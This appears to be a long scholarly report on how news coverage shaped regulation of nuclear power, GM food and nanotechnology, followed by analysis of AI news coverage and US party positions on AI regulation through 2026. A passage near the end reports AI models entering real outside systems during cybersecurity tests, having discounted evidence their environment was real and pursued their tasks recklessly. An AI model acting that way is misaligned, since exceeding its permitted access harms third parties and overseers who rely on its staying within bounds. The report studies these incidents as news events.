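*Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, by Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones, traces part of this problem to the American origins of the research. American scholars concentrated on interest groups, think tanks and individual campaigners, and scholars of parliamentary systems, where parties are usually more cohesive, doubted that this work applied there. The studies it introduces do not settle how much parties matter. One found that parties were central to policymaking in Belgium, while another found no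 significant role for them in British urban policy. Green-Pedersen's research on euthanasia in Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium may be more useful here. Whether euthanasia became a political issue depended on whether parties could link it to a conflict they already had. German Greens could do that with nuclear power, but neither American party had an obvious way to do it with GM soya.

A broader measure would count any open disagreement among people with authority, including scientists inside an agency or governments inside the EU. It fits the American nuclear case, in which the commission's own experts doubted reactors' emergency cooling systems, and the split among European governments over GM food. But it is easy to apply inconsistently. Representative Dennis Kucinich introduced bills on GM food for years, and in 2009 the European Parliament rejected the European Commission's view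 that existing laws covered nanomaterials. Both would count as disagreements, but a researcher who already knows that the resulting rules were mild will be tempted to dismiss them as minor.

### How little seven rows can decide

The next table marks each proposed cause as present or absent. A row fits if the cause is present and the rule is strict, or if the cause is absent and the rule is not strict.

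| Proposed cause | Rows that fit | Rows that do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tone | 7, or 6 if American coverage of GM food counts as hostile | Possibly GM food in the United States |
| Heavy coverage | 6 | Nuclear in France |
| Accident or scandal involving the technology | 3 | Nuclear in the United States and France, GM food in both places |
| Division between parties | 5 | Nuclear in the United States, GM food in the EU |
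| Open disagreement of any kind among elites | 7, if small disputes do not count | None |
| Several venues able to block the technology | 7 | None |
| Weak or divided industry | 3 | Nuclear in the United States and Germany, nanotechnology in both places |

Accidents and the weakness of industry do not explain regulation well. France and Germany faced the same nuclear accidents, but France kept its reactors, and the StarLink corn recall did not lead to a new American law. The American nuclear industry was not yet weak when the Calvert Cliffs ruling slowed licensing in 1971, since utilities were about to order a record number of reactors.

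Hostile tone, elite disagreement and the number of venues fit the table equally well, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. They may also work together. A hostile article has more effect where readers can take a complaint to a court or a state government, and a court dispute gives reporters something to write about. The number of venues does not fully explain the outcome in Germany, where states and courts could obstruct individual plants but closing all of them required a majority in the federal parliament.

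Even a perfect fit is weak evidence with so few cases. Suppose that a cause has no effect at all and happens to be present in three of the seven rows. The number of ways to choose three rows from seven is:

7! / (3! × 4!) = 35

The cause would therefore match the three strict rows by luck once in 35 times, or about 3 per cent. If American coverage of GM food counts as hostile, four rows have hostile coverage, and the chance that those four include all three strict rows is 4 in 35, or about 11 per cent. One debatable judgement about one newspaper market makes that much difference. Trying several causes makes a lucky match more likely still. With seven irrelevant causes, each present in three rows, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is:

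1 − (34/35)⁷ ≈ 0.18

These sums also wrongly assume that the rows are independent. Germany and France reacted to the same accidents, and European officials wrote their rules on nanotechnology with the GM dispute in mind.

### Do politicians follow the news?

Researchers can partly make up for having so few technologies to compare by comparing hundreds of months or news stories instead. But few of them study the whole route from an article to a law, according to *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013). Media scholars mostly measure effects on the public. Policy scholars study what governments do, and some used to assume that press attention was the same as public attention. The nuclear case shows why that is risky, since most Americans still accepted nuclear power after magazines had turned against it.

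Wolfe and colleagues think the press more often amplifies a political process than starts one. In the United States, for example, violent crime rose quickly from the late 1960s, and press coverage, public concern and congressional attention rose with it. Public concern fell during the 1970s as people worried more about the economy, but the press and Congress stayed interested. Federal spending on crime began a long rise in the mid-1980s, and the cycle of attention and policymaking continued even after the crime rate had stopped rising. In a cycle like this, knowing whether the press or politicians moved first may reveal little about what kept it going. The same caution applies to the order of events in the nuclear and GM disputes.

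A group led from the University of Antwerp has looked for the effect in media storms, which *Two faces of media attention* defines as sudden, sustained surges in coverage of an item. The paper finds that storms have a similar shape in American and Belgian news. In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) then tested whether storms affect Congress. They classified 31,034 front-page stories from the *New York Times* and 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006 by topic, and compared 16 domestic topics month by month. To count as a storm, coverage had to reach at least two and a half times the previous week's level, fill at least a fifth of the front page and last at least a week. The analysis included 61 domestic storms.

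When a topic's share of the front page rose by one percentage point, averaged over three months, its share of hearings rose by about 0.44 points. A second model allowed the effect to change during storms:

extra share of hearings per point of coverage = 0.26 + 0.13 × (storm months in the past three)

One storm month therefore raises the effect of an additional story by half, and two double it. But the model also lowers a topic's starting level by 2.4 points for each storm month. The larger effect per story makes up for this only once the topic fills about 18 per cent of the front page over the three months (2.4 / 0.13). Below that level, the model predicts fewer hearings than the same amount of coverage would bring without a storm, so a short storm does not necessarily produce more hearings than steady coverage.

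Public concern, measured by Gallup's question about the country's most important problem, had no significant effect on hearings. This supports the idea that politicians can respond to the news without waiting for voters. But the model explains only about 5 per cent of the variation over time within topics. Hearings also influenced coverage, though less strongly, and Walgrave and colleagues do not claim that the press acts independently of events. A hurricane, for example, can lead to both front-page coverage and a congressional hearing. They also measured the volume of coverage but not its tone, so their results support Mazur's emphasis on the quantity of news more than they support any claim about hostility.

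By their definition, GM food almost certainly never caused a media storm in the United States. The front page of the *New York Times* carried about 54 stories a week, so a storm needed about 11. The *Times* and the *Washington Post* together printed eight front-page articles on plant biotechnology in all of 2000, the year of the StarLink recall. If media storms influence Congress, the lack of one is another possible reason it passed no law.

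Hardy (2016), in *Media Storms*, compared 36 storms in Belgium between 2001 and 2008 with 36 randomly chosen ordinary stories.

| Reaction in the Belgian parliament | Storms | Ordinary stories |
|---|---|---|
| Any reaction | 78% | 39% |
| Statement by a member | 39% | 22% |
| Statement by the prime minister | 39% | 3% |

Storms had about twice as many news items as ordinary stories, which accounts for part of the gap. After Hardy adjusted for that, a storm's effect on whether parliament reacted at all was significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. Only about five of the 72 stories led to a bill. Hardy concludes that storms seldom change the course of legislation and more often speed up action that politicians had already planned. Germany's exit from nuclear power in 2011 fits this description, because two parties had passed an exit law nine years earlier.

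### Words more than laws

Much of the disagreement among earlier studies comes from whether they measured what politicians talk about or changes in the law. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) compared 19 of them. Almost half found that the media had a strong effect on politicians' priorities, four found a considerable effect, three a weak one and four hardly any. Every study that found a strong effect had measured what the paper calls a symbolic agenda, such as presidential speeches or debates. Studies of laws and budgets found much smaller effects. *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda* counts more than thirty further studies between 2005 and 2015, but *Media, political agendas and public policy* (van Aelst, 2014) still concludes that the media affect what politicians say more than the laws they pass. Congressional hearings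 are closer to the symbolic end, so the storm research does not contradict this conclusion.

Walgrave and Van Aelst also suggest that politicians are more likely to react to negative coverage, to new issues, to problems that people cannot observe for themselves, and to stories that many outlets tell in the same way. They expect politicians to react less during election campaigns, when parties supply most of the news. Nuclear power, GM food and nanotechnology were all new and hard for ordinary people to judge, so those two conditions cannot explain why the rules differed. Agreement among outlets might explain it, since German newspapers and television pressed the same question about German reactors in 2011, while *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* treated GM food quite differently in 1999.

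Walgrave and Van Aelst expect most quick reactions to be symbolic and most substantial ones to be slow, because a new law needs votes, money and agreement within the government. The British government responded quickly to grey goo in 2003 by asking two scientific academies for a report, which committed it to little. Angela Merkel's first step after Fukushima, suspending the longer operating lives of German reactors, was both quick and substantial. Walgrave and Van Aelst expect that combination mainly in strong presidential systems, which Germany does not have. But heavy coverage of German reactors had barely begun when she acted, so she was probably not reacting to the press.

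Heavy coverage can delay a law. Wolfe's research on Congress found that bills with more media attention took longer to pass, though coverage had no direct effect on whether they passed. Conflict in the news can harden positions and make compromise more difficult. But Van Aelst cites interviews in which American officials said that intense coverage pushed them to decide before they were ready and moved decisions to more senior people.

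This research suggests that coverage has a fairly strong effect on what politicians discuss and a much weaker one on what they enact. Coverage may therefore help explain why European ministers were discussing GM food in 1999, but it does less to explain why they halted approvals while Congress did not.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

People remember nuclear power and GM food because they caused long public disputes, and nanotechnology is included here because scientists expected it to cause one. A fairer sample would also include technologies that received hostile coverage but no new rules, and others that governments restricted while the press ignored them. Such cases are hard to find because few people had a reason to write their history.

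The same problem affects individual events. A partial meltdown near Detroit in 1966 and the deaths of two Chinese factory workers, reported in 2009, received little coverage, and both would be easy to leave out of a list of trigger events. *What Is a Media Storm?*, a UC Davis paper by Amber Boydstun and three co-authors, tries to correct for this by examining why some events set off a surge of coverage when very similar ones do not. Nobody has done this for the history of technology regulation.

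The entries for tone do not all measure the same thing either, because some researchers judged article titles, while others rated single statements, counted words or relied on their general reading. "Hostile" in one row may therefore be milder than "mixed" in another. Comparisons within a single study avoid this problem. Those between Britain and Germany on nuclear risk, and between Britain and the United States on GM crops, give less support to the idea that tone decides policy.

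Newspapers also mattered more in 1975 or 1999 than they do now. Some evidence suggests that the basic pattern of news has survived. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) examined media storms across dozens of news outlets and found that coverage usually peaked within a few days and then declined gradually, broadly as it had on newspaper front pages. But it leaves the question of how news outlets, social media and political leaders interact for later research. Unlike British newspaper readers in 1999, people who now choose their news sources by party may never see the same story, or may see it with opposite accounts of who is to blame.

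### Why some rules lasted

Party division may matter more to whether a rule survives than to whether it is adopted. Each condition below comes from only one or two rows of the table, so the conditions are hypotheses that could easily fail for other technologies, including AI.

- Rules lasted when government and opposition had both voted for them, as with Germany's 2011 nuclear exit. The 2010 extension of reactor lives, which lacked that support, soon fell.
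- Rules lasted while they blocked something that hardly anyone wanted to do. Wisconsin and Illinois relaxed their limits on new reactors only when interest in nuclear power returned.
- Rules were vulnerable when they threatened something already in use, as France's plan to reduce its reliance on nuclear power did.
- Routine procedures outlived public attention. The American review of new chemicals still covers nanoscale materials without any public campaign to sustain it.
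- A compromise lasted when it let dissenters go their own way. The EU's 2015 directive on growing GM crops did this for national governments.
- A state rule invited preemption when it imposed costs on national companies, as Vermont's law on labelling GM food did.
- Old rules lost some of their reach when a new version of the technology offered clearer benefits and industry united behind it. This happened with gene-edited plants in the EU, though not with the original GM crops.
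- Some rules survived in a weaker form, such as the EU's notification requirement for nanomaterials in cosmetics.

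## News coverage of AI, 2014 to 2026

AI has had far more news coverage than nanotechnology or American GM crops ever did. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) searched a news database for 41 AI terms and found about 1.2 million English-language articles from 30 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, or nearly 36,000 a month. Most studies that count both favourable and unfavourable coverage find more that is favourable, although the gap narrowed in 2026. Only a small part of the coverage concerns the catastrophic risks that recent AI safety laws address.

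### Products, privacy and early warnings

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned that AI might threaten humanity. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied *New York Times* coverage from 1986 to 2016, and reported in 2017 that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009 and had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. According to *My Boss the Computer* (Mantello, Ho and colleagues, 2021), fears about losing control of AI, ethics and jobs grew within that coverage, as did hopes for healthcare and education. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, describes Fast and Horvitz's study as showing a move from optimism to criticism. That overstates the change, because coverage remained more optimistic than pessimistic overall even as the worries grew.

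Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020) looked only at articles about the ethics of AI. According to Mantello and colleagues, this coverage was enthusiastic in 2014 and more critical and balanced by 2018, with privacy as the most prominent issue. The study included fewer than 1,000 articles, and articles about ethical problems are likely to be more critical than AI news in general.

Everyday coverage of AI was mostly about business. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of the British press, in which nearly 60 per cent of AI articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nanotechnology coverage had similarly relied on press releases.

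Bias and surveillance then became a second storyline, especially in coverage of facial recognition. Researchers showed that some systems made more mistakes with women of colour, and American newspapers reported that police had arrested people the software had wrongly identified. This storyline fits the public accountability frame from the nuclear dispute better than the runaway technology frame, because the complaint was that companies and police forces used a faulty tool without answering for it.

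### How negative the coverage is

American coverage became slightly more negative as AI became better known. In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) used software that scores emotional words to rate 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. Tone fell by 0.031 standard deviations a year, or about 0.22 over seven years. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average article at the end of the period was more negative than about 59% of articles at the start. Language about the future became slightly more hopeful over the same years. Paluch searched for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so the sample excludes articles that mentioned only ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022.

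*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) also compared AI news with other news. Its sample came from 12 large English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and ran from January 2022 to September 2024. It included 8,924 articles mainly about AI and 4,000 from the same search that mentioned AI only in passing or matched the search by accident. Two language models judged whether each article was positive, neutral or negative and named the moral of its story.

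| Region | Negative, AI articles | Negative, other articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American journalists wrote more negatively about AI than journalists elsewhere, but they wrote even more negatively about other subjects. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, such as a warning about greed or risk. The gap fell to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for this general negativity. These results are evidence against the claim that American journalists are biased against AI in particular. They are not conclusive, because the comparison articles were not a random sample of all news.

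The choice of comparison countries also matters. Content analysts have found that Chinese state-aligned media hardly mention risk, so almost any free press would look negative by comparison. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) cites a study in which American articles on generative AI were more positive than those from other English-speaking countries, mostly because of local and specialised outlets. Piper and Pearman's 12 large organisations would not have included many such outlets.

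Studies of leading newspapers find that their coverage of AI is cautious more often than it is alarmed or enthusiastic. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculation. Articles were more positive when only a tool's developers or sellers discussed it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports a similar result for American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023. These newspapers often treated the spread of AI as inevitable but were unsure where it would lead.

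The most recent figures come from CARMA, a company that measures press coverage for public relations clients. Its report, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), analyses 6,006 articles that leading outlets in 45 markets published from January to June 2026. The table compares these figures with CARMA's for 2025 and with those in *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (Constructive Institute, 2026), for which researchers hand-coded 498 articles about AI in companies.

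| Coverage | Favourable | Neutral or balanced | Unfavourable | Tone index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish news on AI in companies, 2025 | 47% | 32% | 21% | +0.26 |
| Leading outlets worldwide, 2025 | 57% | 30% | 13% | +0.44 |
| Leading outlets worldwide, first half of 2026 | 47% | 25% | 28% | +0.19 |

The share of unfavourable articles in the worldwide sample more than doubled in a year. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* describes the 2025 sample as 12,000 articles from 37 markets, so the markets added in 2026 could account for part of the increase. Even after this increase, coverage of AI was much more favourable than American headlines about nanotechnology had been, though those headlines came only from articles about its risks.

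### Extinction, jobs, children and data centres

The risk of human extinction from AI became a major news story in March 2023, when the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes other researchers' objection that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms AI companies were already causing. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a shorter statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Journalists could now quote experts and executives on both sides, and indexing theory predicts that they will report this kind of disagreement.

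*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) lists four narratives that researchers identified in news coverage of AI. One stresses existential risk, another stresses immediate harm to society, a third gives weight to both, and the fourth, "effective accelerationism", calls for faster development.

The argument over extinction was prominent but took up a small part of the news. Allaham and colleagues obtained the full text of 42,853 articles from 27 countries. Of these articles, 16,312 reported at least one harm or risk from AI. They used a language model to sort the harms into categories, and an article could belong to more than one.

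| Type of harm | Share of articles that reported any harm |
|---|---|
| Harm to society, including jobs, the economy and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, including child abuse images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, or 2.8 per cent of the AI articles in the sample. In a check against human coders, the model put about 15 per cent of the harms in a clearly wrong category, so the smaller percentages are approximate. The researchers could not open most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls.

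Jobs were already a large subject in that period, and coverage later linked them more closely to particular companies. In the first half of 2026, 11 per cent of coverage of chief executives and AI concerned layoffs, according to Sanchis. Of those articles, 52 per cent were negative and 18 per cent positive. Meta, Amazon, HSBC and others became examples in the debate over whether AI was replacing staff.

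Stories about children followed lawsuits in 2024 and 2025, when American parents sued the chatbot companies Character.AI and OpenAI after teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves. Sanchis describes the 2026 coverage of AI and young people as overwhelmingly negative, with stories about loneliness, emotional dependence, fake images and the loss of entry-level jobs. Because these stories present young people as needing protection, they imply remedies such as age limits and safeguards in schools, which have little to do with how a laboratory tests its most powerful model.

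AI's use of electricity took longer to become a major topic. Environmental harm appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of the articles on AI harms that Allaham and colleagues collected up to October 2024. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), which tracks AI risks in financial news, finds that early coverage of social and environmental harm was mostly about automation, employment and inequality. The largest peaks in this coverage, in 2024 and 2025, were associated with data centres' use of electricity and water, their carbon emissions and the few permanent jobs they create. Fortune (2025) reported signs of an AI backlash in that November's American elections, as many voters objected to local data centres.

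In CARMA's worldwide sample, however, environmental impact made up only 4 per cent of objections to AI in 2026, compared with 13 per cent for job losses and 32 per cent for a broad category of ethical concerns. Data centres are a local issue, so a survey of 500 leading outlets would miss much of the reporting in the towns that host them. Media Matters' *Local news coverage shows Trump's pledge to electricity ratepayers* found disputes in both Republican and Democratic states, and complaints that went beyond electricity bills.

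### How much of it concerns safety laws

California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, deals with catastrophic harm, such as an AI helping someone make biological weapons, a very large cyberattack, or a developer losing control of its model. Sanchis counted the reasons given in early 2026 news coverage for distrusting AI, and asked 6,300 people in 19 countries which risks they considered serious.

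| Risk | Share of reasons in the news | Share of the public who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 20% | 45% |
| Misinformation and fake images | 19% | 46% |
| Cybercrime and fraud | 18% | 51% |
| Loss of privacy | 15% | 43% |
| AI beyond human oversight | 13% | 40% |
| Autonomous weapons | 8% | 36% |
| Bias and discrimination | 5% | 20% |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | 1% | 22% |

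Only the order of the two columns is comparable, because the news figures add up to roughly 100 per cent, whereas people in the survey could choose several risks. Oversight and dangerous weapons together made up 14 per cent of the reasons in the news. Adding all cybercrime would raise that to 32 per cent, but much of it is ordinary fraud that the safety laws do not address. Loss of human oversight was the leading risk in the news in late 2025, but cybercrime and misinformation had overtaken it by 2026.

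More of the public worried about biological and chemical weapons than one might expect from these news figures. This does not show that people had thought much about these weapons, because the survey itself raised the subject. Still, a government seeking public support for its safety laws would not have to rely on people who had read about the subject.

Favourable stories still outnumber all of these. Productivity and business remained the main theme of coverage in 2026. Opportunities made up 67 per cent of the mentions that CARMA classified as either an opportunity or a risk, down from 72 per cent in 2025. Competition between the United States and China had also become a leading storyline. A reader who sees AI as an arms race may conclude that safety rules would help the other side win, even if the coverage never mentions regulation.

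### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

*Recognize the bias?* (Shaikh and Moran, 2022) analysed 451 articles about facial recognition from 23 American outlets and concluded that the outlets' partisanship shaped their coverage. Earlier British research had found that right-leaning outlets wrote more about investment and national security, and left-leaning ones more about discrimination and privacy. *Does the Media's Partisanship Influence News Coverage on Artificial Intelligence Issues?* (Chang, 2024) found a similar divide in South Korea, where conservative outlets focused on the value of developing AI.

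In later American studies, outlets differ less in tone than in the subjects they cover. In Paluch's sample, coverage became less positive at about the same rate in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. In the month after ChatGPT's release, it became more positive in left-leaning and centrist outlets and less positive in right-leaning ones, but that comparison covers only a few weeks.

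*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) classified the risks described in 7,893 American articles published between 2022 and 2024. It took its ratings of each outlet's politics from a fact-checking website.

| Risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, inequality and the environment | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
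| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

These figures leave out moderate outlets, which published most of the articles, and the right-leaning column represents only about 460 articles. The figure for discrimination is high on the right because right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets described the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman and mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour. Both sides also feared misuse, but the right worried that governments would make AI "woke", while the left worried that AI would promote far-right conspiracy theories.

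In Allaham and colleagues' worldwide sample, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles on AI harms, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-leaning outlets. Left-leaning outlets mentioned environmental harm more often, in 2.4 per cent of such articles compared with 0.7 per cent. When American right-leaning outlets wrote about unsafe AI systems, they tended to describe mass harm or loss of control, while left-leaning ones described systems that did not work properly.

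People who share this worry may still disagree about rules, because a reader who distrusts the government's influence over AI may not want officials to inspect it. Outlets may also judge a policy by who proposed it. AllSides, a company that rates media bias, argues that Fox News described AI policy as "control" under a Democratic administration and as a way to win under a Republican one.

Television coverage may be starting to present data centres as a partisan issue. Media Matters' *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat* quotes a host who said in October 2025 that opposition came from residents and not from government. In June 2026, according to Media Matters, another Fox Business host attributed the resistance to Democrats. The change from "residents" to "Democrats" would be consistent with a new elite cue, but two clips cannot establish a trend, and Media Matters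 is a left-leaning watchdog that selects its examples.

### What risk coverage does to opinion

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three online experiments with 10,800 participants. People read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. This is evidence against the claim, made by critics of the 2023 letter, that talk of extinction would distract the public from them. But reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from following the news for months, and the experiments did not test whether the added concern lasted.

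Mantello and colleagues cite research by Neri and Cozman suggesting that warnings from well-known figures such as Hawking and Musk could also change how people judge the risks of AI.

Outside experiments, news coverage and public feeling recently moved in opposite directions. Sanchis reports that the share of people who named trust as their strongest feeling about AI rose from 26 per cent in 2025 to 30 per cent in 2026, while the share of coverage that conveyed trust fell from 35 to 26 per cent. Sanchis suggests that people were relying more on their own use of AI. Few Americans ever had such direct experience of a nuclear plant. The change in opinion is small, though, and news coverage could still have lowered trust if other influences raised it more.

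### Possible trigger events

New models have seldom changed the tone of coverage by themselves. Paluch compared the trend in tone in the 30 days before and after three OpenAI releases. Neither GPT-1 in 2018 nor ChatGPT in 2022 produced a reliable change overall. Tone did decline after the release of GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, but few people outside the field had heard of that model. A likelier cause is the murder of George Floyd by a police officer three days earlier. In the protests that followed, police use of facial recognition drew criticism, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted its sale.

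Political conflict had a clearer effect on the volume of coverage. Stories about military AI surged in 2026 after war broke out between the United States and Iran. Anthropic, which had long presented itself as the safety-conscious AI company, received 4 per cent of coverage of AI companies in 2025 and 17 per cent in the first half of 2026. Sanchis attributes the rise to the company's public disputes with the US government over military uses and export controls. Anthropic's years of warnings had attracted less attention than these disputes, as the indexing theory would predict.

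The incidents most relevant to safety laws became public that summer. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three.

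These events can be framed in at least two ways. The Indian Express called the Google case a "breakout" in its headline, which suggests runaway technology. Anthropic's account of a faulty test and a reckless model is closer to the public accountability frame, in which the remedy is better testing and outside inspection. The companies confirmed the incidents themselves, which may have limited the outrage, since reporters did not have to expose a cover-up. Unlike the accident at Three Mile Island, the incidents did not force families from their homes.

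It is too early to say whether the disclosures changed the tone of the news or public opinion, because CARMA's latest figures stop in June. The disclosures could not have prompted the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which legislators had already passed. Nor could they have prompted the letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development, because it appeared two days before Anthropic's first disclosure.

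Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. The incidents may have influenced them, but AI's very rapid progress in those months also gave them a reason to speak. By early December their proposals had not led to a federal safety law. This fits Walgrave and Van Aelst's expectation that people will first react to a news story mostly with words.

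## The American parties and AI regulation, 2019 to 2026

American state legislatures considered about 150 bills on AI between 2019 and 2022, and some passed with strong support from both parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), attribute this agreement mainly to AI being a new issue. Neither party had claimed it as its own, so legislators had few cues from political elites to follow. By the November 2026 elections, the parties had taken clearly different sides on data centres, but not yet on most other questions about AI.

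### Early agreement in the states

In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. About two-thirds of the offices were Republican. Of those who replied, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and the parties did not differ significantly on this. When asked to choose between two statements about AI's social and ethical risks, 73 per cent said the risks were a major concern, and the rest said they would not be too difficult to address. The parties were also close on this question, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans calling the risks a major concern.

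Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about how the government should regulate. Formal regulation was favoured by 67 per cent of Democrats but only 38 per cent of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less willing to expand the government's expertise in AI. On police use of AI, 51 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. On self-driving vehicles, where neither party had an established position, 28 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans thought so.

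Only about 43 Democrats took part, so a percentage for them could easily be wrong by 15 points in either direction. A result of "no significant difference" may mean only that the sample was too small to detect one. Nobody replied from California, which later passed an AI safety law.

### An Idaho bail bill

Jacobson and colleagues propose four triggers that can divide legislators by party: how they define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part, and which policy subsystem handles the issue. A policy subsystem is the network of committees, agencies and interest groups that usually deals with a subject, such as criminal justice or education. In 2019 an Idaho bill nearly set off all four triggers.

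The bill concerned pretrial risk assessments, which use software to help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It would have required proof that the software was free from bias. Supporters told a House committee that the software could let racial bias into the courts. One representative denied that such bias existed, and a defence lawyers' association objected that the existing bail system was the real injustice. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then began to stress a different problem, that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor.

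The policy tool changed along with the problem. After the bill narrowly passed the committee, legislators dropped the requirement to prove that the software was free of bias. The final version gave the public access to all documents about the software, and companies could not withhold them as trade secrets.

The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurance companies, was the bill's most active supporter. Those companies lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to want stricter rules for the software. Republicans could therefore vote for regulation and still side with an established industry.

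The American Civil Liberties Union helped move the bill out of its original policy subsystem. Its representative described a lawsuit over an algorithm that Idaho had used to make decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. This broadened the subject to government use of AI in general, on which the parties had no fixed positions, and so interested legislators who had opposed the bill. The legislature passed it unanimously. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic subsystem shopping. It resembles venue shopping, except that campaigners move an issue to a different field of policy, and the same legislature can still decide it.

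Two Colorado laws suggest that the strictness of a law alone does not divide the parties. In 2021 the state required insurers to test their pricing software for discrimination and report on it. Ten insurance associations opposed the bill, twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote. A stricter law the next year temporarily stopped police and schools from buying more facial recognition software, but won some Republican votes. Six academics testified in favour, and only two witnesses, both from the security industry, testified against.

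These cases cannot establish which trigger matters most, because several changed together in each state. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so they could have missed party disputes that stopped a bill. None of the four cases involved the catastrophic risks that the newer safety laws address.

### Why agreement narrowed

Some of the early agreement may have hidden different aims. In 2019 Illinois required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. The bill left its House committee without debate or witnesses. Democrats could see it as a first step towards stronger rules, and Republicans as a mild rule that accepted the use of AI in hiring. Two years later, the legislature considered requiring employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied only on AI to choose interviewees. The proposal had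 no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans voted against it, and some legislators called it an unacceptable burden on small businesses. Jacobson and colleagues describe the earlier agreement as a possible "pseudo-consensus".

They think other conditions that helped early bills were also disappearing. AI developers at first left much of the lobbying to their customers, but later coordinated their own across the states. Vague worries about unknown risks had encouraged legislators to consult academics. As those worries turned into proposals about discrimination, policing or jobs, legislators could rely on positions their parties already held.

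### What the polls measured

Americans can appear to agree about AI or to be deeply divided over it, depending on the poll question. People may worry about AI without wanting a new law, or want a law but distrust the government that would enforce it.

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a Pew survey from June 2025. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) covers confidence in companies and the government in February 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) gives the full questions from a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) describes interviews with 1,002 registered voters in May. University of Massachusetts researchers wrote *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking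 Points Memo, 2026), and the most recent survey in the table, of 1,000 adults in August, is theirs.

| Subject | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI itself | "More concerned than excited" about its increased use in daily life | 50% | 51% | 1 | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 |
| AI itself | Its impact on the country over ten years will be negative | 35% | 47% | 12 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 |
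| Companies | Little or no confidence in them "to develop and use AI responsibly" | 53% | 65% | 12 | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
| Government | Little or no confidence in it "to regulate use of AI effectively" | 61% | 74% | 13 | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
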